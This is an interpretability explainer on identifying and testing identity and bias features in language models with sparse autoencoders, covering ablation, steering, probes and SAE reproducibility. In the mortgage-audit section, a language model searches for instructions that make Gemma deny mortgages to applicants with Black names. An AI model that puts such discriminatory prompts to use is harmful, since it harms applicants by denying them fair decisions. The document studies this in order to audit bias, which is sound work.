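Mean ablation has an advantage for identity features because it removes only what differs between identities, as long as the reference is the feature's average in the same template. The invented feature C fires at 8 in template 1 for both women and men. Zero ablation lowers it from 8 to 0, which may well change the output, and a researcher could mistake that change for an effect of identity. Mean ablation leaves it at 8, because its average in that template is also 8.

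An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction changes the model's output even if nobody edits the feature. Adding the edit to the original vector avoids this error. A researcher who instead feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model should use the unedited reconstruction as the baseline.

### What the prompts alone cannot reveal

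Guo and colleagues prove that contrast scores, and any other statistics computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. The argument has five steps:

1. A set of prompts reveals the model's output only at the activation vectors those prompts produce.
2. Those vectors differ from each other along some directions and not along others.
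3. An intervention usually moves the vector at least partly along a direction in which the prompts never differ.
4. Many functions would give the same output on every prompt and yet respond differently to that move.
5. A contrast score is the same for all of these functions, so it can't determine which response is the real one.

For example, suppose an activation vector has only two entries, and two prompts produce the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) with outputs 2 and 6. The output could be twice the first entry plus $t$ times the second, for any $t$, because the second entry is zero in both prompts. If a researcher steers by adding (0, 1), the output changes by $t$, and the two prompts don't determine its size or sign.

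Many activations are the same across a set of template prompts. For example, if every prompt begins "You are a", the activations on those three words never vary, so the data contain no information about what happens when someone edits them. Steering often edits them, because many researchers add the steering direction at every token.

Using more frames helps, but the prompts still can't vary along every direction in activation space. A 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small has 15,360 activation entries at each layer, while 1,000 prompts can differ along at most 999 directions. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each evaluation group had at most 11 prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts differed.

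The proof covers a broad class of possible functions, but a real model is one fixed function, so the proof doesn't establish that contrast scores usually mislead. Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient, which supplies the missing information, and then compare the predictions from the contrast score and the gradient with the results of real interventions.

Guo and colleagues ablated single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, completing antonyms and simple arithmetic. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A probe, fitted by regressing the output on the feature's score at the last token, was right in 17–35% of cases.

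That is worse than chance, but the scoring explains part of the result. It counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that never fires on the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction close to zero. This was rare in Llama, and the probe still did badly there, although only 23 pairs of feature and task were available.

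In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical selection method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

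One reason for the mismatch is that some features fire together. If two features always fire together and only one affects the output, a regression on the other will still predict a strong effect. A feature for the word "Muslim" and a feature for Muslim people would both fire on nearly every template prompt, so a contrast score can't show which one the model uses.

Attribution also has limits. It had the same sign as the real effect of steering for nearly all features when the added amount matched the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for most features. Averaging attribution over prompts from one template measures the feature's effect only in that template.

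### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the tokens that trigger them, from output features, which mainly make certain tokens more likely. They take the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours, which is the kind of list that begins with "myself" for feature 22429. If $L$ is this list and $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, the two scores are:

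$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from $L$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. They measure $P$ after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

Of 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. So a low output score in a middle layer is weak evidence against a feature representing an identity concept.

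A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At a high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained tokens from $L$. Part of this gain is expected, because the output score is based on the same tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a judge model rates the text from 0 to 2, is a more independent test. Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The "2–3x" improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the lower SAE scores originally published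 with AxBench. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

Several later results also favour choosing features by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled that of a trained classifier tended to steer about equally well, so selecting only the top-ranked features can leave out useful neighbours.

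A feature that is easy to explain isn't necessarily good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how well a language model could explain each SAE's features with how well those features steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time.

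They then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised steering scores, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They report a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score, but this figure is the difference between two gains over unfiltered SAEs. Compared directly with selection by output score, their average results are 13–41% better, depending on the model.

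Wang and colleagues' correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't rule out a relationship between individual features. Their selection rule also ignores what the model becomes more or less confident about, so a feature that strongly predicts the next word of a fixed phrase could easily pass it.

### Can bias fall while recognition survives?

Shan and Mueller's ablation study is the most relevant to identity. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT lists of eight names or professions and asked it to put a label after each, as in "Jack - White". The labels were four races, two genders or five levels of education. They used 41 professions and 400 names, with the names split equally among eight combinations of race and gender.

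Labelling a name tests whether the model recognises a group, and Shan and Mueller measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the labels departed from a reference distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers with label $c$ and $R(c)$ is the reference share. For race and gender, the reference is an equal split. For race, the score is 0 if a profession gets all four labels equally often and 2 if it always gets the same one. (The size of the reported scores implies logarithms to base 2.) For education, the reference comes from US labour statistics.

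They selected 100 features per layer by either attribution or correlation. Attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on the label, averaging gradients along a path from zero to the feature's actual activation. Correlation ranks features by how well their activations track the demographic category. They also tried the overlap between the two sets, and the attribution set without that overlap. Then they set the selected features to zero at the last token of each name or profession.

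| Features set to zero | Accuracy on names | KL for professions |
|---|---|---|
| **Race: none** | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution, from names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Correlation, from names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Overlap, from names | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Attribution, from professions | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation, from professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| **Gender: none** | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution, from names | 88.0% | 0.644 |
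| Correlation, from names | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Attribution, from professions | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Correlation, from professions | 87.6% | 0.690 |

For race, removing the attribution features found with names reduced the skew in professions by 34%, while accuracy on names fell by only two percentage points. For gender, the best reduction among these feature sets was 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

For education, by contrast, removing the features chosen by attribution raised the skew from 1.692 to 2.969, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Teachers, for example, went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. Removing the features chosen by correlation lowered the skew to 1.172. Removing the race or gender attribution features found with professions reduced another bias but raised the education skew, to 2.018 and 2.266 respectively.

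#### Identity features and bias features

These results suggest that recognising a group and stereotyping it depend partly on different features. Removing an identity feature should damage recognition, while removing a bias feature should change the stereotyped answers without affecting recognition. By that test, the race attribution features behave more like bias features.

We can't conclude that the study found the identity features. Removing the features that best tracked race in names left accuracy on names at 95.2%, so the model didn't need them to recognise names. Only removing the correlation features found with professions clearly reduced recognition, and this also increased the skew slightly.

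Even calling these "bias features" may overstate what they do. Many of the top attribution features fire on dates and numbers, programming syntax or technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence and links it to demographic groups. But their prompts contain no dates or scientific prose. The prompts have a rigid list format, with a hyphen between each item and its label, so features for structured text may simply help the model fill in the list. One of the published example texts also has several spaced hyphens.

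Other results fit this explanation. Removing attribution features raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another model, by about 30% on average. The best race intervention raised it by only 3.4%, so general damage probably doesn't explain its effect. But when the label had to come before the item, the race ablations reduced accuracy and increased racial bias, so their effect depended heavily on the format.

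Shan and Mueller also tested the gender–profession features on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Removing the attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, which is encouraging because the sentences look nothing like the lists. But removing any of the other three feature sets raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, a difference of at most about three sentences. They report no results for removing random features, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right ones.

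### When steering contradicts the label

A label based on the texts that activate a feature can fail to predict what steering the feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines this with features for how a model talks about itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually test a label by steering one feature at one strength, which is a single cell in a grid. The columns of the grid are different strengths, and the rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions.

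Feature 26221 in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered it while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?":

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying a feature for disclaimers should make the model produce more of them, or at least as many if the rate is already near its maximum. Here the rate fell sharply, and at +500 the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label fits the texts that activate the feature, but it doesn't describe the effect of amplifying it.

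Much of the text at +500 was repetitive, though. Only 12 of 96 answers passed the checks for repetition and word variety, compared with 89 without steering. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing a feature with a similar label left the text almost as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%.

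It's unclear how common such mismatches are. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further convincing case, largely because the text deteriorated at the strengths needed to change its style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also based their labels on their own collection of answers, and a broader set of texts might have produced better labels.

In the study, a common automatic check for repeated words and very short answers found no problems in some sets of text whose word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. A search for "identity effects" that relied on this check could count broken text as a success.

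### How a template artifact can steer identity

Steering a feature can produce text about identities even if the feature represents none of them. Amplifying feature 22429, the possible "as a" detector, could well make GPT-2 write about people who introduce themselves as parents or believers. A judge model that checks only whether the text concerns identity would count this as a success, although the feature may only start the kind of sentence in which identities are common.

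A word detector can do the same for one particular identity. The feature for "primary" made the model write "school" because later layers behaved as if the word had just occurred. A detector for the word "Muslim" could likewise make the model mention mosques and Ramadan. Those words would come from what the model has learned about Muslims, but that knowledge may be entirely in later layers.

Ablation has a similar weakness. Removing a feature for "As a" from the prompt "As a Muslim, I think" might stop the model from treating the noun as a description of the speaker. Its answer would then contain less about Islam, even though the feature has nothing to do with religion. A researcher could notice the problem by running the same ablation on "As a Buddhist, I think", which would also be affected.

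Many random directions passed Danilov and colleagues' steering filter, which illustrates that a loose enough test will pass almost any direction that changes the text. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction has an effect, but a claim about what the direction means depends on which outputs change and which stay the same.

### A sound intervention test

In a better test, the researcher sets the prompts, intervention strengths and expected results in advance, and uses templates that were not used to select the feature. Suppose a researcher selected a candidate feature for "Muslim" with prompts such as "As a Muslim, I think". The table shows how zero-ablating the feature should affect the model's ability to answer a question about each text if the feature has only the role in the column heading.

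| Text and question | Identity feature | Word detector | Frame feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a Muslim and I cycle to work." What is the speaker's religion? | worse | worse | no change |
| "I fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan." What is the speaker's religion? | worse | no change | no change |
| "As a Buddhist, I think rents are too high." What is the speaker's religion? | no change | no change | may be worse |
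| "The word 'Muslim' has six letters." Which word does the sentence mention? | no change | may be worse | no change |
| "As a plumber, I think rents are too high." What is 17 plus 8? | no change | no change | no change |

The questions should avoid the identity word, because a feature that only detects the word would fire on it there too. Separate questions should test for stereotypes. If ablating the feature makes the model less likely to attribute certain opinions to a Muslim speaker, but the model still correctly identifies the speaker's religion, the feature looks more like a bias feature than an identity feature.

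Some of these effects may be small, so it helps to combine them into one number for each held-out template:

$$S_j = \overline{\Delta F}_{\text{Muslim},\,j} - \overline{\Delta F}_{\text{other},\,j}$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in the log-probability of the correct religion, and "other" means speakers of other religions in template $j$. If ablation lowers this log-probability by 1.2 for Muslims and 1.1 for the others, $S_j$ is only −0.1. The feature affects the answer, but hardly more for Muslims than for the others. If $S_j$ is clearly negative in one template and near zero in the rest, the effect probably depends on that template.

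#### Choosing the control features

The same calculation for random features gives a baseline. They should have a density similar to the candidate's on the test prompts, because ablating a silent feature does nothing. The size of the edit should also match:

$$\text{size} = \sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \boldsymbol{\Delta}_t \rVert^2}$$

With 99 such controls, a candidate whose effect is more negative than all of theirs has a p-value of 1/100.

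A researcher who steers several features together has to account for the length of their combined direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 10 each, and 20.8% of answers to unrelated requests broke down. Suppressing one of them at the same strength broke none, but the combined edit was about 1.8 times as large. When the single feature's strength was raised to match, 12.5% of answers broke down, and the difference between the single feature and the combination was no longer clear.

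Random features are a stricter control than random directions. In the same experiment, random directions of the same size broke none of the answers, so feature directions seem more disruptive in general. An identity feature could therefore have a larger effect than random directions just because it is a feature.

Known frame features are an even more useful control, and the frame-swapping procedure adapted from Sun and colleagues provides a list of them. If amplifying a feature for "As a" increases talk of religion as much as amplifying the candidate does, the steering result gives little reason to think the candidate represents an identity rather than the frame.

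#### Choosing the strengths

The candidate feature should have a similar effect over a range of strengths. A reasonable range is a quarter, half, one and two times the feature's highest natural activation, in both directions. Arad and colleagues' output score uses a factor of ten, relative to the most active feature on the prompt. That may help find features that can steer the model, but it's far from the model's normal operation.

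To report the best strength, a researcher should choose it on the selection templates and then test it on the held-out ones. The steered text should also stay about as varied as the unsteered text at every strength. It also makes sense to have people read a sample, since no automatic measure of coherence is fully reliable.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other features may make up for the missing one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that Qwen still wrote normal recipes when they suppressed any one of three features at moderate strength. When they suppressed all three, some recipes had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for size, never produced this pattern, although it damaged the text in other ways. An identity feature could likewise seem unimportant when ablated alone.

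## When no single feature carries the identity

A search done as described so far can still return an empty list, or a few features that each respond to only some of the texts about an identity. An empty list means only that one search, with its particular prompts, SAE and thresholds, found no feature. The model may still represent the identity and even use it, as an audit of mortgage decisions illustrates.

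### Race in mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England asked Gemma-3-12B-IT to approve or deny mortgages for 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people.

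The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name, so the outputs show no sign of bias.

The activations did differ between Black and White names. At the last token of the prompt, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average activation vector for White names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

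They then added multiples of the difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Pushing applications with Black names towards the White average had much less effect, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the result. But the edit was far larger than any change of name would produce. The difference is about 1% as long as a typical activation vector, so the edit was about 40% as long.

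As a control, the researchers computed difference vectors from pairs of names within one racial group. These vectors flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter. Unless the researchers rescaled them, the control used smaller edits and may exaggerate how special the racial direction is. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, decisions about Black names were easier to flip. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering mostly disrupted the answer format.

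In a separate test that left the activations unchanged, another language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without affecting White names. The best instruction produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names on new applications. It explicitly told the model to consider "name and regional markers", but the result still shows that the model can act on the racial associations of names. The other three runs of the search produced gaps of 2 to 22 percentage points.

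Tripathy and Buckmann searched SAE features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, with about 16,000 features in each SAE. They ranked features by the race coefficient in a regression that controlled for the credit variables and county. None of the top features had an evident connection to race.

### Spread out, or missing from the SAE?

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that the SAEs may be too small to have learned a feature for it. They didn't test which explanation is right, but their difference vector could be used to find out.

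An activation vector is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, so the average difference between the two groups, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, splits in the same way:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \Delta\mathbf{e}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\Delta f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the difference in feature $i$'s average activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and $\Delta\mathbf{e}$ is the difference in the average error. The number $s_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the racial difference. The features' shares and the error's share add up to 1, although some can be negative.

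| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 300 features have small shares that add up to 0.9 | The information is spread out |
| The error has a share of 0.8 | The SAE misses most of the difference |
| One feature has a share of 0.6 | The ranking or the feature's label hid it |

If the error has a large share, the next step is to repeat the calculation with a wider SAE. If the second explanation is right, the error's share will shrink and a feature with a large share will appear. Steering with the reconstructed part and the error part separately would show which changes decisions.

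An SAE could easily miss this racial difference, because losing all of it would barely affect the training loss. A vector 1% as long as the activation has 0.01% of its squared length, while the ordinary SAE in the turn-averaging study had a squared error of 16% on single tokens.

The search could also have missed a race feature that exists. The other analyses read the last token, after the instruction to answer "A" or "B", and the SAE analysis probably did too. A feature that fires on the applicant's name would no longer be active there. It would help to read the name tokens as well, and to search for a feature for something the model certainly uses, such as the credit score. If the same method finds no credit-score feature either, its failure to find a race feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

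### When one identity has several features

A wider SAE can create a different problem by dividing an identity among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens. Its evidence concerns the first letters of words, so the identity examples here are extrapolations.

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a general one. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, has separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L". A feature for Hispanic people might similarly split into features for Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans. A researcher can find all three and treat them as a group, so the split isn't necessarily a problem.

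In feature absorption, the general feature still exists but fails to fire in some seemingly arbitrary cases where it should. A feature for Hispanic people might fire on "Hispanic", "Mexican" and "Cuban" but not on "Puerto Rican", because a separate Puerto Rican feature fires in its place.

The sparsity penalty favors combining a broad identity and a narrower one in a single feature. Suppose the model represents a Puerto Rican person as one unit along a "Hispanic" direction plus one unit along a "Puerto Rican" direction at right angles to it. Two separate features would each fire at 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the directions can produce exactly the same vector with a lower penalty, by firing at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. In a Top-K SAE, using one feature instead of two also frees one of the $K$ places for another feature.

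Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words starting with "s" but misses "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature is only weakly aligned with the "starts with S" direction (cosine similarity 0.12), but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Ablation had no significant effect when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand.

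Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

#### How a consistency filter removes the right features

Suppose the prompts about Hispanic people divide equally between Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans. If the general Hispanic feature has split into one feature per group, each fires on 33% of the prompts, so a 40% frequency floor removes all three. If a Puerto Rican feature has instead absorbed part of the general feature, the general feature fires only on the Mexican and Cuban prompts, which are 67% of the total. It then passes the 40% floor but fails a rule that requires 90% in each template.

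Absorption can also make an identity feature look like a word detector. For example, a feature for Christians may fail to fire on a text about a Catholic because a more specific feature supplies the identity instead. Repeating Chanin and colleagues' ablation test on the features that do fire on that text would show whether this has happened. The miss counts against the general feature only if none of those features supplies the identity.

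Chanin and colleagues find the parts of a split concept by training a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They treat an added feature as part of the split if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. For identities, the score should be computed on held-out templates, since a feature that responds to the wording of one template could also raise the score on the templates used for training.

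### Different training runs find different features

The features available to a search also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a counterpart in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They called a feature shared if both methods picked the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

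Later studies use other measures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the chance that a feature reappears in another run by comparing only decoder directions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues report the average similarity between matched features.

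| Study | SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Shared features | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,000 features | Shared features | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 features | Average chance of reappearing | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Top-K SAEs for a language model | Average similarity | 0.80 |

An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean 80% of the features are the same. If half the matched pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. The SAEs also differ in size, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones.

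Training a few more SAEs with different random seeds doesn't uncover every feature. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear explanations, so an identity feature missing from one SAE could exist in another trained on the same data.

Two research groups could each find a feature that detects "woman" well and still be studying different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the best single feature for detecting a given concept worked about as well in the SAEs trained on less data as in the reference.

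#### What replication can add

Finding a feature again with another seed is evidence that it doesn't depend on one set of starting weights, but it doesn't rule out a template artifact. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared automatic explanations, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, so replication should remove some detectors of word fragments. But "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of explanations for stable features and only 4.1% for unstable ones, so a feature for "As a" may well be among the most reproducible in the SAE.

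Requiring features to replicate may also disadvantage rare identities. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature for a small religious group might fail to reappear because the SAE's training data contained few examples, even if the model represents the group clearly.

Repeating the search in SAEs of different widths would test for splitting and absorption. If one feature for Christians in a small SAE corresponds to separate Catholic, Baptist and Orthodox features in a large one, the two results agree better than a one-to-one comparison suggests. Repeating the search in other models would show whether the finding is specific to one model. Activation vectors from different models aren't directly comparable, so the researcher would compare which held-out texts activate the features. Each replication needs new templates, because the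 same prompts can select the same artifact every time.

Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2. Agreement between these SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds.

Comparing decoder directions is also insufficient. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have identical decoder directions and reconstruct equally well but activate different features on the same inputs. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but comparing activations on the identity prompts is an easy precaution.

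Better training methods may reduce the problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Across four small vision and language models, this raised the average similarity between runs to 0.84, about 18% above the average for six types of SAE. The method also tended to find narrower features. For example, one ordinary SAE had a broad "baseball" feature where the new method had several, for concepts such as team names, pitching and field positions. A method that makes features more reproducible could therefore split an identity across more of them.

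### Judging a set, a probe or an average

When the evidence points to several features, it makes sense to test them as a set. Choi and colleagues compared classifiers that used one feature or five on 113 text-classification tasks. With ordinary Top-K SAEs for GPT-2, using five features instead of one raised the average AUC from 0.75 to 0.80. Using sets also has geometric support, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappear individually but together span much the same region of activation space in each run.

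Researchers can choose a set of features by activations or by labels. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to select features for inferring a user's gender. The model must choose features about pronouns, gendered names, titles and self-reference, and exclude weak or indirect associations. This is a sensible way to build a set for explicit gender, but it would leave out many associations that matter in a bias audit.

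A set of features can be harder to interpret than a single one. Detectors for "Muslim", "mosque" and "Ramadan" could together cover almost every text about a Muslim, even though none of them responds to a person's identity. They would also fire on a history of mosque architecture.

A linear probe is a classifier that does not use the SAE. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. In the first-letter task, no SAE feature did as well as Chanin and colleagues' probes.

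Probes also easily pick up accidental differences between groups. Suppose two groups differ by 2 on one measurement, with a standard deviation of 2, and by only 0.1 on a second, independent measurement, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A standard linear classifier weights each measurement by the difference divided by the variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 1,000. If the smaller difference comes from an article or a comma in the template, the probe will rely mostly on that. Even high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

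A difference-of-means direction, such as the one in the mortgage study, requires no fitting. Crossed prompts remove shared frame effects from it, as they do for single features. But the direction still includes everything that changes with the identity, such as the social class that a name suggests.

| Method | Main advantage | Main template problem |
|---|---|---|
| Set of features | Its parts are open to inspection | It can combine several word or frame detectors |
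| Linear probe | It usually detects a known concept best | It can rely on a tiny but consistent difference in wording |
| Difference of means | It is simple and needs no fitting | It mixes the identity with everything that accompanies it |

None of the three methods can separate an identity from its name if the prompts always use that name, so the researcher still has to test with held-out templates, descriptions and denials, as with single features. For a difference of means, the researcher can also calculate one direction per template and compare them. If the directions for "Muslim" minus "Christian" have a cosine similarity of 0.9 across templates, the difference is probably not specific to one template. If the similarity is near zero, averaging the directions will produce one that represents none of the templates well.

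### Are SAEs the right tool for identity?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovery, where the concept is the answer to a question. The researcher starts with an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and asks which concepts predict it. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, even though the researcher couldn't have named it in advance. Detection and steering instead start with a chosen concept, such as dogs, which the researcher wants to find in a text or make the model write about.

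One possible reason for the poor detection results is that an SAE's features come from the activation vector and reproduce it imperfectly, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the vector does. In one steering benchmark, both prompting and further training steered models better than SAE features did. Prompting works well because developers train models to follow instructions.

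The steering comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAEs, because it used the feature that best predicted whether a concept was present, without the output-score filtering that Arad and colleagues later applied. Peng and colleagues acknowledge such improvements and don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts.

The best reason to use an SAE for identity anyway is that, as in the hospital notes, we know the groups in advance but their associations are much harder to list. Likewise, nobody has a complete list of the traits that distinguish the assistant from a character it plays.

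An SAE can also help explain a direction found by another method. The mortgage study's difference vector changes decisions, but the cause could be race, the social class that the names suggest, or something else that differs between the lists. Features that account for large shares of that vector would be candidate explanations, and the researcher could test them with new names. If the new names also vary in social class, for instance, a class feature and a race feature should respond differently.

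This only works if the SAE captures the difference in interpretable features, and the mortgage study found no such features for race. For identity work, it therefore seems best to use a probe or a difference of means to show that the information is present, an intervention to test whether the model uses it, and an SAE to suggest what else comes with it.
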